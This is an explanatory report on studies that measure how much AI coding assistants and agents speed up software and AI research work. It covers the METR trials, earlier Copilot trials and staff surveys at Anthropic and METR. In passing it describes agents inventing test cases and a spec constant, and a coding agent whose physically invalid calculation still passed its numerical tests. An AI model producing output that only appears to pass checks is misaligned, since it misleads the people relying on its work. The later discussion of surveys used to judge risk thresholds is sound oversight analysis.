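Two of the AI tasks took much longer than estimated. Finding out why a test was slow took 4 hours 7 minutes instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took 4 hours 20 minutes instead of one hour. Denicola wondered whether METR had just been unlucky, but decided not to second-guess the result because estimates were wrong in both directions, with and without AI. For example, one bug fix without AI took 6 minutes instead of the estimated 20.

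The agent often failed to follow the project's conventions, even with many examples in neighboring files. It left out links to the bugs its tests were for, and it made up new things to test instead of reproducing what users had reported. Even after the prompt had been reworded many times, the agent would write three or four good tests in a row and then make mistakes again. On another task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a constant that is not in the official web specification, with a made-up value of 16, and Denicola could not get it to stop. The model was following a pattern from older parts of the standard.

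The account also suggests why slower work can feel faster. Denicola found repetitive tasks more engaging with AI, because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. Without AI, Denicola sat down and coded, on a familiar project and without distractions. This fits METR's recordings, in which developers were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time when AI was allowed. People may also accept a slower method if it takes less effort, and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the trial.

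Denicola doubts that lack of practice explains much, because agent mode was easy to learn. Denicola thinks it would have been more promising to write detailed instructions for all nine AI tasks, run nine agents at once, and review one agent's code while the others worked. An agent stuck in a loop would then have wasted little time. The trial did not test this approach, because participants worked with one agent at a time.

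### Earlier trials that found gains

The most widely repeated figure comes from *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), which reports a trial of GitHub Copilot in May and June 2022, shortly before the tool's public release. At the time, Copilot mainly suggested the next lines of code. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers and randomly gave 45 of them Copilot. Everyone wrote the same simplified web server in JavaScript and was timed until the program passed 12 automatic tests. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, with more for faster work.

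The developers with Copilot finished in 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. Copilot users therefore took 55.8% less time (interval 21% to 89%), which is about 2.3 times the speed. These averages cover only the 35 people in each group who finished both the task and the survey, so some of the difference could reflect who dropped out, although a slightly larger share of the Copilot group succeeded.

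The participants guessed that Copilot had raised, or would have raised, their productivity by 35%, which underestimated its effect. METR's developers overestimated the effect of AI, so no fixed correction, such as subtracting 40 points from people's estimates, would work in both cases.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tried to make the task more like real work. They randomly assigned 96 Google engineers to work with or without three AI features of the company's code editor, such as autocomplete. The engineers had to add a logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code, using Google's own tools. They took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without. After adjusting for seniority, hours spent coding and use of AI tools, the researchers estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%. The interval around that estimate runs from 40% less time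 to 3% more, so it does not rule out a small slowdown. The researchers were testing their own team's products, which they acknowledge could have biased the results.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers' ordinary work over several months. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer randomly chose which developers or teams got Copilot, or got it first. Among 4,867 developers, those who used it completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%. The estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the electronics manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant.

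The interval is wide partly because many people ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of using Copilot by dividing the invitation's effect on output by its effect on Copilot use. For example, if invitations raised a group's output by 5% and the share of people using Copilot by 20 percentage points, the gain per user would be 5 / 0.2 = 25%. The division also enlarges errors. In this example, an error of 2 percentage points in the effect on output would become an error of 10 points in the gain per user. The method also assumes that an invitation has no effect on people who never use the tool.

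A fourth experiment, also at Accenture, was abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error almost as large. Including it lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

| Trial | What chance assigned | Work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One small program from scratch | Time until tests passed | 56% less time |
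| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One set task in unfamiliar code | Time on the task | 21% less time |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Their ordinary work | Pull requests per week | 26% more |
| Becker and colleagues | 246 tasks by 16 developers | Their own tasks in familiar code | Active time, including changes after review | 19% more time |

### Why the trials point in opposite directions

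The developers in METR's trial used newer and stronger models than Copilot had in 2022, so weaker AI cannot explain the slowdown. The setting is a more likely cause.

One difference between the two trials is the task. The freelancers wrote a simple web server, a kind of program that appears often in models' training data, and they had no existing code to fit in with. Their program only had to pass its tests, whereas in METR's trial a reviewer could reject working code for being untidy or lacking documentation, and the time spent fixing it was included in the measurement. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, notes that every later study of a broader population found a smaller gain than the freelancers' 55%.

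Part of that decline arises because developers do much besides writing code. Suppose they spend 30% of the week on work that Copilot makes 2.3 times faster. The formula for partly accelerated work gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.7 + 0.3/2.3), or about 1.2. A 20% gain across the job is therefore compatible with a much larger gain in the laboratory. The formula cannot explain an overall slowdown, which occurs only if AI makes some of the work slower.

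Experience may explain why METR found a slowdown when other trials found a speedup, but the evidence on seniority is mixed. Less experienced freelancers gained more from Copilot. So did newer and more junior staff at Microsoft, although the differences there were not statistically significant. At Google, the estimated gain was larger for senior engineers, but with a *p*-value of 0.71 this is no real evidence that they benefit more. Knowing the particular code may matter more than seniority. Google's engineers were professionals working in files they had never seen, where AI could save them some searching, while METR's developers already knew where everything was in their code.

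The choice of outcome also matters, because a developer can finish more pull requests while taking longer over the same work. Suppose someone used to complete four pull requests in eight hours. With AI, the same work takes 9.5 hours, but they split it into five pull requests. The work takes 19% longer, yet pull requests per hour rise 5%, from 0.5 to 0.53, so a trial would find a slowdown if it timed the work and a gain if it counted pull requests. To prevent this, Becker and colleagues defined the tasks before assigning which ones allowed AI. Cui and colleagues argue that a company's habits keep the size of a pull request fairly stable, which is plausible but does not rule out a shift of a few percent.

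The choice of outcome is a problem throughout this research. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of AI coding assistants, though a single study typically used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer that holds in every setting.

### What trials from 2026 add

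New trials have become harder to run. METR's second trial had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Several 2026 studies cover outcomes other than speed.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which some professional software engineers were given AI while they learned a new programming library. Those with AI were not significantly faster than those without it, and they scored 17% lower on a later quiz. This suggests that AI doesn't always speed up work with unfamiliar material. Engineers who handed the work over to AI tended to learn less than those who engaged with it, but the engineers chose how to use AI, so the difference may be due to who they were rather than how they used it. Other trials of AI and learning have had different results. In one with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores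 on a later test taken without AI.

Loss of skill would make every trial described here harder to interpret, because each compares work with AI to work without it. If people get worse at working without AI, its measured benefit grows even when they produce no more with it than before. That larger figure correctly measures how much an organization depends on AI today, but it would overstate the organization's progress since the time before AI.

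*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, a trial registered by Bennett (2026), scores the quality of participants' work against a rubric. Participants first take tests of coding knowledge, experience with AI, working memory and other abilities, so the researchers can see who gains most from AI. The trial also tests whether AI helps less when the requirements arrive as an interview transcript, which is closer to how people learn what a client wants. The models that participants use also attempt every task on their own, which helps show whether the person still adds anything. An organization with thousands of agents needs to know this before it decides where to put its staff. Most trials can't show it because they only compare people with AI to people without it.

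*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a smaller industrial case study. Over two full days, a team of robot programmers did each type of task once with an agent and once without AI, with a different task each time so that nobody could reuse an answer. Each person served as their own comparison, as in METR's trial. The team lead set a time limit for each task, and people who ran out of time had to move on. Such limits can hide differences, since a task that would take five hours without AI and three with it would be recorded as two hours both times under a two-hour limit.

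Company data cover far more people but usually lack random assignment. Microsoft studied tens of thousands of its engineers as it introduced two command-line agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 24% more merged pull requests and warns that these are not the same as value delivered. Because the tools were not randomly assigned, the researchers had to separate the agents' effect from differences between engineers who adopted them and those who did not.

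### What trials of individuals leave out

An organization's research can speed up or slow down in ways none of these trials would record. METR counted the time developers spent responding to a review, but not the reviewer's time, which grows if AI leads people to submit more changes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI-written software, cites a study of open-source projects in which an AI assistant led to more contributions but also more coordination. One person's use of AI can also help colleagues. If an engineer uses AI to build a tool that saves 20 colleagues an hour a week, people in both arms of the trial benefit, so the comparison misses most of the gain.

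Trials with short tasks also miss later effects. METR stopped timing when the code was ready to merge, and the freelancer trial stopped timing when the code passed the tests. Another study cited in *The Customer Is the Builder* found that an early gain in speed came with a lasting rise in the complexity of the code, which can make later changes harder. A research project may last months, long enough for that complexity to matter and for AI to help in ways that a two-hour task doesn't allow, such as keeping experiments running overnight.

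In METR's trial, an hour on a task was an hour of one person's attention. Someone supervising nine agents splits that hour among nine tasks, and each task may take longer from start to finish even though the person gets more done. To detect that gain, a trial would have to measure the whole batch of work rather than time each task separately.

The trials also start from a goal that somebody has already chosen. In research, people have to decide which experiment is worth running and whether to believe its result. *The Customer Is the Builder* describes a physicist who noticed that a coding agent's calculation was physically invalid, although the code had passed its numerical tests. A trial that measured the time until the tests passed would have recorded a fast success, even though the project would have had a wrong result if the physicist hadn't caught the error.

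## Why the trial could not simply be repeated

The slowdown METR measured in early 2025 applied to the AI tools of that time. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, but it could not get a reliable answer. Such a trial needs developers willing to do some of their work without AI, and a growing number were unwilling. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the estimates and gives reasons for distrusting them.

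### What the second trial found

As before, METR randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each of the developers' own open-source tasks. This time 57 developers took part, ten of them from the first trial. The trial covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories, each holding one project's code. The 47 newcomers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

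METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). This means the returning developers worked about 1.22 times as fast with AI and the newcomers about 1.04 times as fast, though both intervals include a small slowdown.

The returning developers' result appears to reverse the earlier 19% slowdown, but only ten of the original 16 came back. If large, familiar projects had caused the first slowdown, the newcomers, who worked on smaller and newer projects, should have gained more than the returning developers. Their estimated gain was lower, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

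METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, basing this mainly on what participants said in conversation. It calls the trial data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, describing the data as a sign of "material acceleration", but also calls the trial method unreliable.

### Missing developers and missing tasks

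During 2025, many open-source developers started using coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. More of them then told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. One participant said working without AI was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The developers who refuse tend to expect the most from AI. If their expectations are even roughly right, those who remain benefit less from it than the average developer.

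The pay cut probably drove some people away too. METR judges from its interviews and surveys that higher expectations of AI mattered more. The trial cannot separate the two causes because everyone in it received the lower rate.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

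In a hypothetical example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI makes three of them five times faster and the other seven 6% faster. If the developer withholds the first three, the trial will measure only a 6% speedup.

- The trial covers seven tasks, which take 7 hours without AI and 7 / 1.06 = 6.6 hours with it. The measured speed-up is 1.06 times.
- All ten tasks take 10 hours without AI and (3 × 0.2) + 6.6 = 7.2 hours with it. The true speed-up is 10 / 7.2, or about 1.39 times.

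The trial is right about the seven tasks and wrong only as an estimate for all ten. Recruiting more developers who behave the same way would produce a more precise 1.06. (METR's regression averages the proportional change in each task instead of adding up hours. For all ten tasks it would give about 1.69, but for the seven it would still give 1.06.)

The size of the error depends on how much work people withhold. Although up to half of developers withheld something, METR believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and of tasks. If the developer in the illustration had withheld only one fast task, and the other two had been ordinary, the true figure would be 1.15. Even if AI did all three withheld tasks instantly, the figure could not exceed 10 / 6.6, or about 1.51.

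Those limits assume that every task is the same length. If lengths vary, withholding a single long task can make the trial miss most of the speed-up. Suppose a developer submits ten two-hour tasks, which AI speeds up by 6%, and withholds one that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The trial again measures a speed-up of 1.06 times, but the whole workload falls from 40 hours to 20.9, a speed-up of 1.92 times.

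### Unfinished work and differences in quality

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if the draw had forbidden AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This is a more basic problem than withholding tasks before the draw, which removes the same kinds of work from both sides of the trial and leaves them comparable. Tasks abandoned after the draw come mostly from the side without AI, so the two sides no longer match. If developers abandon the longest tasks, the average time without AI is too short and AI appears less useful than it is. Adjusting for each developer's advance forecast helps, but it cannot account for difficulties discovered only after starting.

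Some developers also told METR that the quality of their work, such as how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. The trial then compares times for work of different quality. It understates the benefit of AI if developers use it to add tests they would otherwise skip, and overstates the benefit if they accept code that is harder to maintain.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds, because large gains go unmeasured when people refuse to take part or withhold tasks. METR is judging that these errors outweigh differences in quality, which could make the estimates too high.

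### Counting hours when several agents run at once

Developers also had trouble saying how long a task had taken. While an agent worked, they often switched to something unrelated, so the time between starting and finishing a task no longer matched the time they had spent on it.

In another invented example, a developer has three tasks that would each take two hours by hand. With an agent, each takes half an hour of instructions, an hour of the agent working alone, and half an hour of checking. The developer staggers the tasks over a morning.

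| Task | Developer gives instructions | Agent works alone | Developer checks the result | Elapsed time | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00–9:30 | 9:30–10:30 | 10:30–11:00 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| B | 9:30–10:00 | 10:00–11:00 | 11:00–11:30 | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| C | 10:00–10:30 | 10:30–11:30 | 11:30–12:00 | 2 hours | 1 hour |

Each task took two hours from start to finish, as it would have by hand, so AI saved no elapsed time. But the developer worked twice as fast measured by hours of attention, finishing six hours of work in three. Attention is the better measure of how much one person can get done, though elapsed time still matters if a colleague is waiting for task A before starting an experiment.

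Randomizing by task also interferes with this way of working. If each task has an even chance of allowing AI, the chance that all three do is one in eight. So while an agent spends an hour on one task, the developer may be working on another that must be done by hand, and has to decide which task to record that hour under.

One solution is to estimate attention from the records of agent sessions. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. The method divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts a window once if the person typed at least one message in it, however many sessions were active. It then splits the ten minutes equally among the sessions the person typed in. This avoids counting the same minutes twice, but it misses any long stretch in which someone reads an agent's code without typing.

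METR then had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same successful work. Dividing that estimate by the time people spent gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13. The person with the largest factor, 11.6 on the central estimate, ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, not counting the helpers those agents launched. The other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.5 agents and had factors between 2.1 and 6.3.

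This pattern suggests that trials with one task at a time may understate what AI can do, though data from seven people cannot show that running more agents caused the larger savings. METR treats the figures as soft upper bounds on uplift. The transcripts leave out work done without AI, and the language model's time estimates were usually longer than people's. The transcripts also include Cadillac tasks, which people would not have done without AI. In a check of eight pull requests by one staff member, such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours.

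### How large the bias could be

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the outside analyst TFD looked for signs of the missing gains in the data METR released. Across the whole sample, AI reduced task time by about 6%. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. A second model allowed the effect to vary by developer, and the largest estimated reduction for any developer was 25%.

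TFD used these differences to guess at what was missing, assuming that selection had removed half the sample and that the missing half gained more. The calculation has three steps:

1. Average the overall effect with a version raised by the gap between the two kinds of task: (6 + 13) / 2 = 9.5%.
2. Do the same for the developer who gained most: (25 + 32) / 2 = 28.5%.
3. Average the two results, which gives 19%, or 20% in TFD's own calculation.

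A 20% reduction in time means working 1.25 times as fast. TFD uses assumptions that favor large gains, including the one-hour cutoff, and presents the result as a rough test of how much selection might matter. The analysis does not estimate uncertainty, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be due to chance.

The reanalysis gives a reason to doubt that the missing tasks bias the result much. Developers withhold a task because they expect AI to help a great deal, but on the submitted tasks where they expected a large gain, the measured gain was modest. If the withheld tasks resemble those, the bias is small. But developers submitted only tasks they were willing to risk doing by hand. If AI actually cuts a task from 20 hours to two, the data may contain no similar task, and then reweighting cannot recover its effect.

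### Trials that people might still accept

METR has proposed shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay. People may agree to work without AI for a few days even if they would refuse to for several months, and they would then have less reason to hold tasks back. But they could postpone the work that suits AI until the trial ends, and a few days is too short for most research projects. Trials also cost more as AI improves, as METR pointed out in its report on a survey of technical workers. If a task takes one hour with AI and ten without, and equal numbers of tasks are done each way, about 91% of the paid hours go to work without AI.

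Giving everyone the same task prevents people from withholding work. METR's fixed-task pilot also compared two models, so it asked nobody to work without AI. It limited active working time instead of elapsed time, which deals with the problem of running several agents. The pilot is the only trial of this kind in METR's list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, between the February update and the end of November.

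Comparing two models does not measure the total benefit of AI. In principle, researchers could compare each model with the one before and multiply the speed-ups, but the errors would multiply too. If three successive comparisons were each 20% too high, the product would be 73% too high. Researchers would still need to compare the first model with no AI. A single fixed task may also suit one model unusually well.

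Another option is to randomize by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody can then choose tasks based on whether they might have to do them without AI. But METR expects more people to refuse to take part, because half of them would have to give up AI completely. The trial would also need many more participants.

### Randomizing teams

A trial that assigned whole teams would capture effects that a trial of individuals misses, such as those of shared tools and extra reviewing on a team's output. A team could also reorganize its work around AI.

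Assigning whole teams provides less information than assigning the same number of people individually. Members of a team share a manager and a project, so their results tend to rise and fall together. With *m* people per team and a correlation ρ between teammates' results, the effective number of participants shrinks by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 20 teams of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 200 people provide about as much information as 71 assigned individually. An AI company would also have to accept slower work from half its teams, perhaps for months, while its competitors carried on.

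### Using the timing of access

An observational study does not require anyone to give up AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Their data cover 718 firms and about 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change at firms that had not yet adopted the tools from the change at firms that had. If output rose from 40 to 52 units at adopters and from 40 to 44 at the others, the estimated effect would be 12 − 4 = 8 units, or 20% of the initial output.

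After firms adopted agents, their developers added 30% more lines of code and made 23% more pull requests. Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in completed work, measured by the tasks firms marked as resolved in their project-tracking software, and could rule out an increase above 12%. This design covers whole firms, including time spent on review, and lets people choose their tasks freely. It assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that security checks, legal approval and pilot programs delay adoption for reasons unrelated to a firm's growth, which is plausible but a weaker basis for comparison than random assignment.

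A company could remove that assumption by randomly choosing who gets a new model first. Everyone would keep the tools they already had, so few people would have a reason to refuse. But the comparison would last only until the last group got access, and people who know their turn is coming may save work that suits the new model for later. It would also measure the gain over the previous model, as the fixed-task pilot does. Randomizing by team would make people less likely to borrow a colleague's access.

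A US export control directive accidentally came close to creating such an experiment in June 2026, when it made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days regardless of what its users wanted. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used the model in the three days before the suspension and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The share of the first group's pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, and most of their work moved to Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

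The timing was outside the developers' control, but the outcome was a poor measure of productivity. Before Fable 5 was released, this group already merged 92.7% of its pull requests within a week, so no model could have raised the rate by more than 7.3 points. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, Hua found that authors had merged 95% themselves and that 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge meant little more than that the author was satisfied. After access returned, only 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, which diluted any effect further. A company that randomized the timing of access would need an outcome that can still improve, such as how long a team takes to finish an experiment that independent reviewers accept.

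## What staff surveys report, and how far to trust them

A company can survey its entire research staff in one day about how much AI helps them, without requiring anyone to give up AI, and it can ask about a model that no outsider has used. But each respondent has to imagine doing the same work without AI, and people can misjudge this badly. The developers in METR's first trial did so even after finishing the work.

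### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and got 50% more done because of it. They estimated that a year earlier the figures were 28% and 20%.

Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* had to choose one of eight answers to the question "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" The answers ranged from "I get less done than before", through steps of 20 percentage points, to getting more than 100% more done in the same time. Someone who worked 2.1 times as fast would choose the same answer as someone who worked eight times as fast, so the average depends on what number the analyst assigns to the top band. About 14% of respondents reported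 a gain above 100%. Counting each of them as 150% more productive instead of 110% would raise the average by 0.14 × 40, or about 6 percentage points.

Anthropic also asked staff how much of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. The average answer was 27%. Staff gave examples such as interactive dashboards, documentation and small repairs to badly structured code.

That answer allows a rough correction to the 50% gain. If Claude was involved in 59% of the work and 27% of that was new, new work made up 0.59 × 0.27, or 16%, of the total. Someone who produces 1.5 times as much as before therefore produces only 1.5 × 0.84 = 1.26 times as much of the work they used to do. The new work is worth something, but probably less than its volume suggests, so the gain in value would be somewhere between 26% and 50%. (This takes people's answers at face value. It also assumes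 that "percentage of your work" means a share of output, which the questionnaire did not specify.)

Staff said they spent slightly less time on each kind of task and produced considerably more. Their answers about time were split, but some people spent much longer on a task with Claude, either because they were cleaning up its code or because they kept working on problems they would once have abandoned. Anthropic points out that merged pull requests per engineer rose 67% when it adopted Claude Code, which roughly matches the 50% gain staff reported. This is weak support for their estimate, because small repairs that nobody would have made by hand raise both numbers.

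For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. They estimated productivity gains from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% and a mean of 152%. The sample is so small that removing a single answer of 700% would lower the mean to about 115%, calculated as (16 × 152 − 700) / 15. Anthropic deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance roles, whereas its earlier surveys had focused on heavy users and produced higher estimates.

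The best-known figure comes from a March 2026 poll about Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic surveyed 130 employees from its research teams. *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much output as they would have without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on regardless. The model's system card had earlier described the result as about four times the productivity among technical staff, and noted that answers varied widely. Staff had first received the model on February 24, so they had used it for five weeks at most.

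| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | How much more they get done in the same time | 50% more on average |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff | Productivity gain from the model | Median 100% more, mean 152% more |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | Median about 4 times |
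| METR, February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers, mostly elsewhere | Speed, and value of work, compared with no AI | Median 3 times for speed, 1.4 to 2 times for value |

The growth across Anthropic's three surveys is partly real and partly a result of how the company measured it. The models improved greatly, but the respondents, the wording and the kind of average changed each time. The system card for Mythos Preview gives a geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n answers. For answers of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4, while the ordinary mean is 5. The medians are easier to compare, and they rose from 2 for Opus 4.6 to about 4 for Mythos Preview.

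Anthropic was less specific in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which gives no survey figure in its section on research acceleration. Anthropic says it combines staff estimates with records of use and output, but cannot be fully open about these measures for competitive reasons. It interprets them as showing a meaningful acceleration, mostly in carrying out engineering work, but well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

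### What "four times" could mean

Greenblatt found the Mythos Preview figure hard to interpret, partly because Anthropic had not published the question or how long people spent answering it. It was also unclear whether Anthropic believed the figure. The company wrote that it took the result seriously and that the result matched its own experience, which could be an endorsement of a radical claim or a polite way of reporting a quick poll. The poll was almost the only direct public evidence of how much the model sped up research, and outsiders could not form their own impression because the model was not publicly available.

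Greenblatt's own guess of about 1.55 was for serial labor acceleration, which compares AI's help with having everyone work faster. Greenblatt also guessed that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would give an answer closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Anthropic later explained that the question was about projects people would have worked on anyway, which answers part of the complaint, since a website that nobody needed should not count. But people can still do extra work within an ordinary project. For example, a hypothetical researcher might spend 90% of the week on core work, which AI makes 1.67 times faster, and 10% on additional plots, dashboards and checks, which AI makes 25 times faster. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 0.9 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 25 = 4 weeks, of which core work accounts for only 1.5. The researcher could truthfully report a factor of 4,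 but Greenblatt's 1.55 would also be about right if the extras were worth little.

Anthropic does not accept that the real figure is so low. It now expects the true uplift in March was "somewhat lower" than the poll suggested, but it finds the overall claim plausible. According to Anthropic, a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI. It also describes some valuable work that would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Customers would have noticed the drop in errors, but counting four years as time saved overstates the gain, because nobody would have spent that long on the fixes.

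Anthropic's main argument against alarm is that faster individuals do not speed up research by the same factor, because testing ideas also takes compute. It estimates that a fourfold uplift made overall progress less than twice as fast. That argument can't be applied without knowing what staff meant by four, which the poll does not establish. The gap between 4 and 1.55 may come mostly from different definitions, or Anthropic and Greenblatt may disagree about how useful the model was.

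### METR's survey of 349 technical workers

METR tried to separate speed from value by asking about both. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 people, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had been programming for 12 years and had used AI agents for coding for seven months. One question was about speed. Three others approached the value of a person's work in different ways:

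- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- How many copies of you, working without AI, would your team need to hire to replace you?
- What fraction of the value would you have produced without AI?

METR defined value as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. It designed the questions about months and fractions to match, so someone who would have needed two months without AI to do one month's work should say that they would have produced half the value in that month. But the two sets of answers differed noticeably. Across the three questions, the median ranged from 1.4 to 2. Wording could therefore raise the median by 43% (2 / 1.4), slightly more than the 40% gain that the lowest median represents.

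The median for speed was 3. METR had expected speed to be higher than value but was surprised the gap was not larger.

METR also asked the same question about three dates. The median respondent recalled a value uplift of 1.3 in March 2025, reported 2 for March 2026 and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR notes that the recalled figure is close to what the developers in its first trial believed in early 2025. That trial measured a slowdown, so the agreement shows that people's beliefs are stable but gives no reason to think they are accurate. The forecast will be a better test because METR can ask the same people again in 2027.

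### How METR checked the answers

METR gave respondents points for each sign that they were careless or confused. For example, respondents got points if their estimates of how they divided their working time added up to at least 150%, by far the most common problem. They got three points if one answer implied that AI made a person clearly less productive and another implied the opposite, and three more if the contradiction was severe. They got one point if their answers about months and copies differed by a factor of three or more. METR removed the ten respondents, out of 359, who had more than five points.

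The remaining answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, so most people seem to have had a fairly consistent impression of how much AI helps them. METR says this does not make the impression correct. Someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled the value of their work can answer "two months", "two copies" and "half" without contradicting themselves.

METR also examined the claims of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the last two.

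METR therefore could not confirm any of the seven. But the most extreme answers in any survey are the most likely to contain large errors, so the check is only weak evidence about the accuracy of answers like 2. METR thinks averages as high as the ones in its survey are plausible, but suspects that people would give lower numbers if they thought for longer.

METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group it studied. They know about METR's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them, which may have made their answers more accurate, or too cautious. They may also do work that AI helps with less. METR leans weakly towards the view that its staff were more accurate, which would mean other groups' answers are too high.

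In a final check, the median respondent was willing to give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. This is consistent with AI being very useful to them, but METR considers the evidence weak. METR did not know respondents' salaries and had Claude estimate them, and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. An employee's willingness to pay is also a poor guide to the value of their work, because most of that value goes to the employer.

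The sample limits how far the results apply to AI companies. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts, and only about 2% of those it emailed replied. Those who did may have had unusually strong views on AI. People who used AI more reported larger gains.

### Asking whether AI could replace a researcher

Anthropic has also used surveys to decide whether a model is close to a dangerous level of capability. In its Opus 4.6 survey, 16 people judged whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools and software. At the time, a model able to do all of such a researcher's work would have required stricter safeguards. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so the company relied mainly on the survey to conclude that the model fell short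 of that threshold.

At first, 11 of the 16 people said that this was unlikely, three said it was likely and two said the model could already do it. Some of the five who thought replacement possible had given other answers that seemed to contradict this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either used an easier or different standard or become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 out of 16.

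Anthropic then used this result in its February 2026 Risk Report to support the conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes the survey in detail. METR had access to the survey questions, which Anthropic did not include in the Risk Report.

It rated the coarse answer options as a significant problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. Even if all 16 had chosen that option, the result would have been compatible with a risk far too high to call very low.

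METR also doubted that people could answer accurately, because developers in its trial had badly misjudged AI's effect. It was especially skeptical when staff who had spent little time using a model judged how good it might become with better tools. METR rated this problem as significant too.

The survey's framing could have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title included the safety level at issue, and Anthropic told staff that the survey was a main input to the decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR called this a minor issue, since there is nothing wrong with telling people what a survey is for.

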